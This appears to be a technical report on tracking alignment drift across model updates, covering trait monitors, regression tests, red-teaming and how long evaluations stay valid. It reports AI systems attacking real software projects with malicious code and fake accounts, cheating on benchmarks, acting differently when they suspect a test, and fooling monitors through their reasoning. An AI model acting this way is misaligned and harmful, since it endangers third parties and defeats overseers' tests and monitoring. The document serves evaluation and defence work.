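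When 75% of the training data was harmful, the model's self-interest score fell by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off, with the same weights in both cases. With reasoning on, the bound on the hidden drift was about 3 points. This bound doesn't include variation between servers, which was also up to 3 points for the unmodified model.

Even a short stretch of reasoning reduced the drift. In a separate run, the drift at 75% was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, which the software usually cut off before it was finished. Kaplan also tested replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence. In that test, the drift was 23 points with neither reasoning nor filler, 15 with filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The effect of filler is uncertain, because only one of the four comparisons between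 filler and no reasoning clearly excluded chance.

Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies, so the model doesn't seem to have been using acceptable answers to conceal harmful plans in its reasoning. At 100% harmful data, aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer was more common, occurring in 22 of 335 cases.

Kaplan describes reasoning as hiding a drift that was there all along, but one of his own explanations casts doubt on that. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, leaving little drift in the reasoning mode to hide. He also suggests that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would help to decide between these explanations, but he hasn't tried it. A ceiling effect can explain only part of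 the gap, since the model had plenty of room to fall by more than 1 point.

Whatever the explanation, a safety result obtained with reasoning on doesn't cover products where the operator has shortened or disabled reasoning, as operators often do to save money. The result also depends on how the test handles unfinished reasoning. In the main experiments, Kaplan's software discarded replies that ran out of tokens and retried. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and took the answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at 75% harmful data.

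The experiments also reproduced Qi and colleagues' result. After training on correct medical advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Neither comparison was planned, and the Llama drop is about the smallest that could be detected with 35 questions. Neither model became less aligned on self-interest.

These opposite results show why the choice of reference version matters. Kaplan's reference, the model trained on correct advice, isolates the effect of bad data. A maintainer deciding whether to release an update needs to know the total change, including any loss of refusals caused by training on harmless data, so the main comparison should be with the version users have now. With reasoning off, the share of aligned self-interest answers fell from 82.8% in the unmodified Qwen to 44.8% in the version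 trained on harmful advice, a fall of 38 points instead of 43.

Overall scores can also hide a large change in a single disposition. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan found an average drift of −2.6 points across seven dispositions, which was within the noise, but self-interest had fallen by about 18 points.

### Counting changed outcomes

Kaplan's instrument needs questions written for each disposition. A maintainer can get a rougher warning from a simpler statistic, which Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for running deployed models, define as

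D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g gives the kind of outcome the system reaches, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. The maintainer estimates D by running both versions on the regression suite.

D can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. Suppose Northwind's support chatbot declines 100 of 1,000 stored requests. After an update it still declines 100, but 30 of those are requests it used to answer, and it now answers 30 that it used to decline. The refusal rate is 10% both times, but D is 6%. Someone should then read the 60 changed cases. As Abbas and colleagues point out, a change isn't necessarily a failure, since the update may have corrected a mistake.

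The statistic does not detect changes of content within the same kind of outcome. If the chatbot switches from naming Okafor as chief executive to naming Ana Ruiz, D stays at zero because the chatbot answered both times. D also stays at zero if the answers become flattering or false. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness separately. KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts can also detect changes in wording, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and does not show whether the new wording is worse.

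D also weights all changes equally. An updated model that starts authorising refunds without a check counts the same as one that starts declining to write limericks, so a maintainer should count each type of change separately.

Randomness causes a further problem, which the formula leaves out by giving each version one fixed outcome per request. Suppose the old version declines a certain request with probability p and the new one with probability q. The chance that two sampled outcomes differ is

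p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the old and new versions both refuse a prompt 10% of the time, nothing has changed, but their outcomes still differ 18% of the time. If the new version's refusal rate rises to 20%, they differ 26% of the time. If it falls to zero, they differ only 10% of the time, less often than for an unchanged model. A maintainer should therefore run the old version twice to measure how often its outcomes normally differ, and also compare the two versions' refusal rates. In their 2023 study of ChatGPT, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that two runs of the same version differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, depending on the model.

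*RADE* proposes the statistic but does not test it. The statistic's main attraction is that it takes little effort to use, because nobody has to judge which outcome was right until someone inspects the cases that changed.

### Reading drift inside the model

A developer with access to the weights can also look for drift before the model writes anything. As a model processes text, each layer produces vectors called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to find a direction in these vectors that corresponds to a character trait. The developer runs the model under conditions that bring out the trait, then under conditions that bring out its opposite, and averages the activations in each case. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a persona vector. If later activations shift in the direction of this vector, the trait may be getting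 stronger. The developer can also subtract some of the vector from the activations while the model runs, to suppress the trait without retraining.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that tracks seven traits together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. It works as follows:

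1. For each trait, the original model reads 30 questions under five instructions that express the trait and five that contradict it. This gives 150 activations on each side. The difference between their averages, scaled to length one, is the trait's direction d.
2. During fine-tuning, the software regularly runs the current version on 115 neutral prompts and averages the activations at one layer, giving a vector h.
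3. The reading for each trait is h · d, and its drift is the change from the original model.
4. A statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs whose behaviour the researchers had measured, turns the seven drifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% triggers a warning.

The researchers fitted the monitor for four models of 7 to 9 billion weights using four datasets, then tested it on three other datasets. It missed four of 217 dangerous versions (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of 251 safe ones (2.0%), all in runs that later became dangerous. A single persona vector for evil missed 3.7% of the dangerous versions but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. Training loss, which developers already watch, missed 47% of the dangerous versions.

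In 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor fired before the misbehaviour only four times, at the same check 16 times and after it four times. It is therefore mainly useful for saving money, since a developer can run it often and reserve full behavioural tests for versions that trigger it.

The monitor also needs recalibration whenever conditions change. It missed every dangerous version of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights when applied without refitting, and 16% of them after refitting. When fitted to LoRA runs, it missed about a fifth of dangerous versions produced by training that changed all the weights. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned before the run began, and recalibration didn't properly fix this. This is a problem for maintenance because each update may start from the previous one and inherit undetected drift.

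Kaplan ran the same trait readings on his medical models. With 75% harmful data, Qwen's power-seeking reading moved 71% as far as it did with fully harmful data. So did the model's behaviour with reasoning off, but its behaviour with reasoning on hardly changed. The match between the reading and the reasoning-off behaviour is impressive but partly expected, because the readings were also taken with reasoning off, before the model had written anything, so they couldn't reflect the effects of later reasoning.

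Readings and behaviour can also disagree after harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet the model's answers became no more self-interested. A large movement can therefore show only that the model has been fine-tuned. Similarly, Nghiem and colleagues found that training Llama on good advice about extreme sports moved its activations 72% as far as training it on dangerous advice did. Their monitor could still distinguish the two because it uses the pattern across all seven traits. A maintainer who watches only one trait would need a comparison model trained on harmless data, as in Kaplan's design.

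Training noise also limits how precise the measurements are. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. An error estimate that accounts only for the choice of prompts would be far too small.

Only the developer of a closed model can use these methods, unless it gives others access to the activations. Anyone can use them on an open model after doing the calibration. A business that uses a model through an API has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour, and Kaplan's results suggest that testing with reasoning off recovers much of what the internal readings would have shown.

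### How far the measurements carry over to real updates

The measurement studies used small models. Kaplan tested two with 8 or 9 billion weights, and Nghiem and colleagues tested none larger than 14 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effects of training on insecure code spread consistently only in models above 200 billion weights, so the drift Kaplan measured may understate what the same data would do to a frontier model. But a frontier model might also reason well enough to keep more of the drift out of its answers, which nobody has measured.

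The drift was also deliberate. A monthly refresh doesn't contain thousands of harmful medical answers, so any drift it causes is likely to be smaller and spread over behaviours that nobody chose in advance. A test that can only detect changes of at least 6.5 points in self-interest could miss it. Kaplan's three sets of questions cover only three of the eight dispositions in his original plan, all of them in chat. Models that act through tools may drift differently. He cites work in which further safety training made a model look aligned in chat while it still misbehaved as an agent.

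Finally, the questions look like tests. Two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Models that recognise tests can behave differently in them. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results, because the self-interest stems that looked most like tests drifted at least as much as the others. This suggests that recognising the tests didn't hide accidental drift, but the comparison wouldn't expose a model that concealed a change on purpose. Drawing some questions unpredictably from real use would make the tests harder to recognise. Kaplan had no such questions to compare with his own, but a provider can sample them from its own traffic if its privacy rules allow.

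## Adversarial stress-testing from version to version

Drift measurements cover only behaviours that somebody has thought to test. Before it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. In July, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI then built a test based on that failure, in which Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%.

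### Regression suites and red-teaming

A regression suite shows whether known failures have returned. Each test has a fixed starting situation and a fixed rule for passing, so the maintainer can run it on every version and compare failure rates. Red-teaming searches for failures that nobody knows about yet and produces a list whose length depends on how skilled the searchers are and how long they look.

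A maintenance cycle needs both a test suite and red-teaming because an update can bring back an old fault or create a new one. Passing the suite doesn't show how the model behaves in situations outside it, and a red team may never retry last year's failure. Red-team failure counts are also a poor way to compare versions. An increase from 8 failures in the last version to 12 in this one could mean that the model got worse or that the team got better at finding failures.

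Replaying attacks found on the old version makes the new version look more robust than it is. Suppose each version fails on 100 of 1,000 possible attacks, and the two sets of 100 are unrelated. If red-teamers find all 100 attacks that work on the old version, only about 10 of them will also work on the new one. The new version will appear to be a 90% improvement, even though the two are equally weak. For a fair comparison, the team has to search the new version just as hard, then run the attacks from both searches on both versions.

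New tests should also be run on older models, so that their results can be compared with those of newer ones. When UK AISI expanded its tests of whether models sabotage safety research, it ran the expanded suite on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as well as on early copies of two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Turning a failure into a permanent test

Suppose a tester finds that Northwind's support chatbot refunds an order without checking it if the customer claims to be writing for Tom Okafor. The maintainer can turn this into a regression test as follows:

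1. Run the same conversation many times and record how often the chatbot fails.
2. Change one detail at a time, such as the name or the urgent tone, to find out what triggers the failure.
3. Define failure by what happened, not by what the chatbot wrote. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of red-teaming services, points out that a reply can appear to comply when no action took place, and that an action can leave no trace in the reply. Here the test should check whether a mock payment system recorded a refund.
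4. Add variants, and add genuine refund requests that the chatbot should grant. Otherwise a chatbot that refuses every refund would pass.
5. Confirm that the faulty version fails the finished test.

Checking that a test can detect bad behavior matters most when every current model passes it. Anthropic simulated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. None of eight production Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks did so in 38% of runs. This result makes it less likely that the production models passed only because the simulation was broken.

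Anthropic has made this scenario and two others a standard part of its pre-release testing. The other two are exercises with no permitted solution and tasks that a model can't finish without probing the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. The change was visible in public documents by November. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section of the new models' system card on their tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, the sites programmers install software from.

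The monitors around a model also need regression tests. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a package registry while reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later ran an offline monitor on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, which made them look permitted, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

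### Human, automated and agent-based red-teaming

In human red-teaming, people try to make the product fail, read each reply and decide what to try next. They can recognise a kind of failure that nobody had named beforehand, but they are slow and expensive.

Automated red-teaming runs a similar loop in software. The maintainer chooses an objective, such as getting an agent to reveal a private file, and a channel for the attack, such as incoming email. A generator model writes candidate inputs, the target system processes them, and a judge marks the results. Successful attempts guide the next round.

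*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts these methods by what they keep for reuse, from individual prompts to archives of varied attacks and general strategies. It criticises the methods for recording what worked but not the conditions that made it work. Its own system keeps explanations that later evidence can refute. For Northwind, the explanation "the chatbot skips the check when a message names a senior employee" would be more useful than fifty successful messages, because the developer could use it to find what to repair and to predict new cases.

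In agent-based red-teaming, an auditor model plays the user and the environment over a long task. It makes up the responses from websites and tools, and adapts to what the target model does. This method is suited to finding failures that emerge only after hours of work. Petri, an open tool from Anthropic, works this way.

Automated attacks can be very cheap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used one model to generate attacks on an agent called OpenClaw, at an average cost of no more than $0.10 per success, or at most about $50 for the first 500. Those 500 covered all nine of the study's risk categories and all twelve of its attack strategies. Somebody still has to work out how many distinct faults they reveal, since many may exploit the same one.

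Most evidence comparing AI agents with human testers comes from penetration testing, where testers attack computer networks instead of models. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested two configurations of an agent, costing $18.21 and $59 an hour, which found similar numbers of vulnerabilities. An average American tester's salary is equivalent to about $60 an hour. The best human participants were more likely to build on a vulnerability they had found, while the agent tended to report it and move on. In one case, the agent reported one flaw in a device but missed a much more serious one.

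Comparisons on the models themselves are harder to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that open competitions attract many beginners, so the average human success rate understates what a skilled attacker can do. Counting attempts doesn't help either, because software can make thousands in the time a person makes one.

A maintainer can also look for failures that have already happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three incidents, but missed a group of records that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

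### The AISI incident and its replay

AISI's July exercise was a capture-the-flag task, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

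In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The exercise was meant to measure the model's hacking ability, not its conduct. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute found out because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

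In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run on several models. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the original model submitted its code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Each model then continued from that summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying tool responses. Separately, they asked each model whether the attack would harm a real person.

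With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 added, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. An extra section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in circumstances where they had answered that attacking would do harm. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. For three of the five, it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

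In Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Such replays have the selection problem described earlier, since they start from a record that researchers chose because Mythos 5 had failed. The other models also have to continue work they didn't do.

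Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also tested eight models on 100 new simulated exercises, with Petri generating the surroundings. Anthropic built a similar test of its own. The Claude results were:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
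| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |

Mythos 5 stands out in both tests, but their figures for Mythos 5.1 differ about a hundredfold. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its auditor tried to draw out misconduct. These failure rates depend on the test as much as on the model, so a maintainer should compare versions only within one test. Even then, the conditions can differ. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 AISI runs, so its 8% figure may be too low.

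On AISI's test, the rate for OpenAI's models rose instead, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring because its reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable successor may be able to overcome. Opus 5 and the later Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

### Why the improvement is ambiguous

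The newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 had done so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

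Simulated tests can overstate the danger from one model and understate it for another, depending on what each model suspects. A model that thinks the websites it encounters are simulated may attack more because it believes nobody would get hurt. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag test, every severely harmful run included reasoning that something in the situation was fake. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead attack less.

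Suppose a model suspects an alignment test in a share a of runs. If it attacks at rate r₁ in those runs and r₀ in the others, the overall rate is

a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Only r₀ describes what the model would do when it doesn't suspect a test. If r₁ is zero and a is close to one, the overall rate is close to zero whatever r₀ is.

The formula also shows how often a model would have to suspect a test for that alone to explain the whole improvement. If Opus 5 never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks 60% of the time, like Mythos 5, then an overall attack rate of 1% means it suspects a test in about 98% of runs (1 − 1/60). Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect one in 99.5% of runs.

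In Anthropic's general audits, awareness of being tested was far less common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the share of audit records in which the models' internal activity linked such awareness to a concrete choice, which was 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If the rates in AISI's scenarios were similar, awareness could not account for most of the fall. But a hacking task with no permitted solution may be much easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary audit. The improvement is probably at least partly real, but the test can't establish how large it is.

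cheema's complaint is that Anthropic reports how often its models recognise tests but hardly estimates how this changes what they do. A developer could measure the effect by running the same scenarios with signs of testing added or removed and comparing attack rates, much as Järviniemi and colleagues varied the evidence about the maintainer.

### How tests wear out

A published test can end up in the next model's training data. Anthropic released the full record of its package-registry incident so that others could study it, and future web crawls may collect both the record and articles about it. A developer can search the training data for the text and remove it, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Leakage into pretraining probably doesn't explain Mythos 5.1's good results, because its general-release counterpart, Fable 5.1, has a published cutoff of June 2026, before AISI's incident.

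Answers can also leak while a test is running. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI agents retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face during an internal cyber evaluation. Anthropic later simulated this incident. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Even a secret test suite loses value if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose ten candidate updates each behave correctly in 90% of situations, and the developer scores them on 100 tests. Luck alone typically moves a score by about 3 points, so the best of the ten will score around 95%. Releasing that candidate raises the reported score without improving the model. This inflation grows if the developer also adjusts the training to improve the score.

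Models are also getting better at recognising tests. On the measure cheema quotes, the share of Anthropic's audits in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice rose to 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In 89% of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for each of the other models.

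### Held-back tests, fresh scenarios and realistic environments

A held-back test is one that nobody uses to train or select the model. If a model does much better on the familiar suite than on comparable held-back tests, the developer has probably fitted the model to that suite.

After its incidents, Anthropic tested for biased reasoning with 12 new scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a prohibition or evidence that its target is real. A grader scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely or measuring it across training runs, so it is unlikely to have tuned the newer models to these scenarios. Their lower scores are therefore better evidence of real improvement than a gain on an old suite would be, although the models could still have recognised the scenarios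 as tests. A held-back test loses this advantage once developers begin using its results to guide training.

Fresh scenarios prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still recognise that it is being tested. AISI generated its 100 exercises with an automated pipeline, and when researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of an exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. Scenarios from one generator may share a style. A language model wrote the messages from supposed humans, and Anthropic notes that they can read that way.

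Realistic environments can make it harder for a model to recognise a test, but they also carry risks. AISI gave its July agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and some of them used it against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. A closed environment is safer, but an agent can still recognise that it is being tested. In an earlier AISI experiment, an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

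AISI's simulations seem realistic enough to be informative for most of the models it tested. They were not realistic enough for GPT-6 Astra, which treated its surroundings as simulated so often that the researchers left it out of the main replay analysis.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because models can be wrong about this. Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated, and OpenAI has reported reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test, because it may not carry over to ordinary work.

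### Training on red-team findings

When red-teamers find a failure, the obvious repair is to train the model on examples of the right behaviour. Northwind's maintainer might write fifty conversations in which the chatbot checks the order even though the customer invokes Okafor. The chatbot could learn to check every refund, as the maintainer wants, or it could learn to distrust Okafor's name or to be careful whenever a conversation resembles a red-team test. Any of these behaviours would pass the new regression test, but only the first would reliably stop an impostor who claims to be a courier.

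Anthropic's replays show that a model's behaviour in one incident can be a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Opus 5 was made to continue from the records of two incidents in which other models had reasoned their way into attacking real systems. It declined to take the next harmful step in every sample that continued Mythos 5's package-registry attack, but almost never declined when continuing an attack by an internal research model. Anthropic gives no sign of having trained Opus 5 on either record, so this isn't a failed fix. But a developer who had tested only the first record would have thought the problem was solved.

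Some evidence suggests that broader training helps. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on its held-back scenarios. Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end. The company didn't find a single root cause for the behaviour, and it presents the link to training as a hypothesis. A direct comparison with training on the reported incidents alone would be stronger evidence.

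Removing the source of a bad behaviour from training may fix more than correcting the latest instance of it. Anthropic suspects that models learn to cross boundaries partly from flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and it has been removing such tasks. The Opus 4.8 variant that attacked the simulated Hugging Face supports this suspicion, because researchers had trained it to cheat on tasks, not to attack websites.

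A maintainer who trains on red-team findings should first set some aside for testing. Northwind could train its chatbot on messages that invoke senior employees, hold back those that invoke couriers, suppliers and banks, and count the fault as fixed only if failures on the held-back messages fall too. The test should also include the genuine refund requests, because a chatbot that has only learned to refuse more requests overall will start rejecting them.

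## How long an evaluation stays valid and when to test again

Suppose Northwind's refund chatbot passes its held-back tests on 1 June. By September, the provider may have updated the model, Northwind may have connected it to a new payment system, and fraudsters may have found better ways to trick it. Northwind can repeat every test after every change, which is expensive, or rely on a result that may be out of date.

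### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that test results have a limited life and that regulators should plan for this. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A test result describes the model that the testers had, meaning particular weights in particular settings.
2. Maintenance changes the weights or the settings.
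3. A change can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change, because the weights that absorb new knowledge also hold the model's safety training.
4. A result from before the change may therefore not describe the model after it.

The essay gives the example of a government institute that receives a model, tests it and writes a report. The report is useful to the public only if they get the same model the institute tested.

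Results for a frozen model stay valid until the next update, as the essay accepts, if the product's settings also stay fixed. Claims about what people could do with the model can go out of date sooner. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to get more out of a model without developing a better one. Users can let it reason for longer, build software around it, or give it restricted data and equipment. For example, a technique for combining many attempts at a problem brought Qwen3 4B, a small open model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A claim that nobody could break into a bank with a model can therefore become false without any change to its weights, even though it remains true that the model failed a particular hacking exercise with particular tools.

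So far, maintenance has changed models in discrete steps. A customer who uses a dated snapshot knows that a result stops applying when they move to another snapshot. But customers can't tell when a result stops applying if they can't see the steps. Kirgis and colleagues got opposite results from the same API name in August and October 2025, and in spring 2026 Anthropic degraded Claude Code without changing the model's weights.

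The experiments on harmless fine-tuning support the premise that updates can have side effects, but they don't show that most updates have serious ones. The same LoRA training on maths problems made one small model far more harmful but left another as safe as before.

A sceptic might reply that a small enough update can't change much. Mathematically this is true, if "small" refers to the model's outputs. Let p(A) be the old model's probability of some behaviour A, such as refusing, and q(A) the new model's. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that

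|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √(KL/2)

where KL is the average KL divergence between their replies, in nats. A divergence of 0.02 nats means that no behaviour can have become more than 10 percentage points more or less common. To guarantee a limit of 1 point, the divergence must be no more than 0.0002 nats. Real updates are usually far larger than that. Above 2 nats the inequality guarantees nothing, and all of Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on general knowledge exceeded that. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of prompt on which the maintainer measured the divergence.

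A more practical objection is that retesting takes too many questions. By Kaplan's formula, detecting a 1-point drift in a single disposition could take almost 1,300, and few maintainers can run that many for every behaviour after every change. But the difficulty of retesting doesn't make the old result any more accurate. A maintainer can run a small regression suite after each change, and repeat the larger tests when the suite's results shift or the change is large.

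The argument therefore shows that a result may not carry over, but not how often that happens. The essay suggests that the evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life. Suppose each update had an independent chance c of materially changing the tested behaviour. The chance that a result still held after n updates would be (1 − c)ⁿ, which for c = 5% falls below half at the fourteenth update. Under this assumption, how long a result stays valid depends on the number of updates rather than the number of days, but nobody has measured c for a commercial model.

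### Models that learn during use

The essay's harder case is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Over six months, CodeBot could become more dangerous without anyone attacking it. Security researchers legitimately discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Most users who object to a refusal have a good reason, so it learns to give way to objections, including those from the few users without a good reason. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously.

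Goemans and colleagues add that malicious users could deliberately feed such a model bad data. Harmful patterns in the weights would be much harder to remove than a document in a retrieval store. CodeBot would also have no natural version numbers, and after an accident it would be hard to tell whether the original training or the later learning caused it. Goemans and colleagues concede that frontier models do not yet use continual learning at scale and that this may be a long way off.

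The problem is more manageable than the essay suggests, because the copy that learns doesn't have to be the copy that serves users. A developer could save the learning copy's weights each night, test them, and serve only versions that pass, so users would always get a frozen model. This would also address the concern in the essay that a model under constant evaluation might learn to pass the tests, since the testers would question a saved copy that learns nothing from the tests. Speed would still be a problem, because any test that takes longer than a night either delays the release or finishes after it. And if CodeBot had a separate set of weights for each of 10,000 customers, the developer would have 10,000 models to test.

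The essay proposes several safeguards, none of them fully developed. One is a **drift limit**, which requires the model to stay within a set distance of the version that passed evaluation and triggers a new evaluation if it doesn't. The developer must measure from that version, because if each day's model were compared only with the previous day's, the rate of dangerous replies could rise by 0.1 points a day without raising an alarm and be about 36 points higher after a year.

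Choosing a distance measure is difficult. Shenfeld and colleagues found that movement in the weights predicts forgetting poorly, while KL divergence and behavioural tests only cover the prompts somebody chose. The measurements are also noisy. A daily check with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would trigger about 18 unnecessary evaluations a year, so the developer would have to set the limit well outside the noise and accept that smaller changes will go unnoticed.

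Update logs would record what the model learned and when. They couldn't prevent harm, but they would make it easier to trace, especially if the developer also saved the weights. Suppose a fault appeared somewhere in a series of 1,024 updates and persisted. The developer could test the version halfway through, rule out the half of the updates that didn't cause the fault, and repeat. A reliable test would identify the responsible update in ten rounds. However, the logs would contain users' conversations, so anyone handling an erasure request would have to search them too.

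The essay also suggests separating stable components that hold safety behaviour from changeable ones that learn. Today's models have no such division. LoRA keeps its added weights separate from the original ones, but the added weights can still override what the original weights would have done. An external filter that never learns from users is easier to keep stable, but its accuracy could still fall if the model starts to phrase dangerous answers in ways the filter was not trained on.

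The essay describes a longer-term hope that researchers will be able to check a model's internal mechanisms after every batch of updates, for example by watching 50 features that implement refusal, but notes that current methods describe a fixed model. Monitoring tools can also become invalid, as Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor did when they applied it to a larger model.

### Testing by date, by update or by threshold

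For a test that runs on fixed dates, a simple formula estimates how long a failure goes unnoticed. Suppose the failure starts at a random time, tests run every T days, and each test independently catches it with probability p. On average, the next test is T/2 days away. Catching the failure takes 1/p tests on average, so the maintainer waits a further 1/p − 1 intervals. The mean delay is

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

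Here is the delay in days for some typical values:

| Time between tests | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 315 | 135 | 55 | 45 |
| 30 days | 105 | 45 | 18 | 15 |
| 7 days | 25 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

A monthly test that catches the failure half the time finds it as quickly, on average, as a perfect quarterly test.

The formula can also help a maintainer decide how often to test when the total number of test conversations is fixed. Suppose Northwind's chatbot wrongly grants a refund in 1% of suspicious conversations. A test with 69 such conversations catches this with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5, so running it monthly gives a mean delay of 45 days. If Northwind instead runs 207 conversations once a quarter, the detection probability p rises to 0.875, but the mean delay lengthens to 58 days. Spreading the same number of conversations evenly over every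 day gives a mean delay of about 43 days, so monthly testing gets nearly all the benefit of testing more often.

Some delays are much longer than the mean. With p = 0.5, one failure in eight goes undetected through three tests, which takes at least six months on a quarterly schedule. It is also optimistic to assume that tests are independent. If a suite contains no questions about a certain behaviour, it will miss a failure there however often it runs.

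Interpreting results adds more delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

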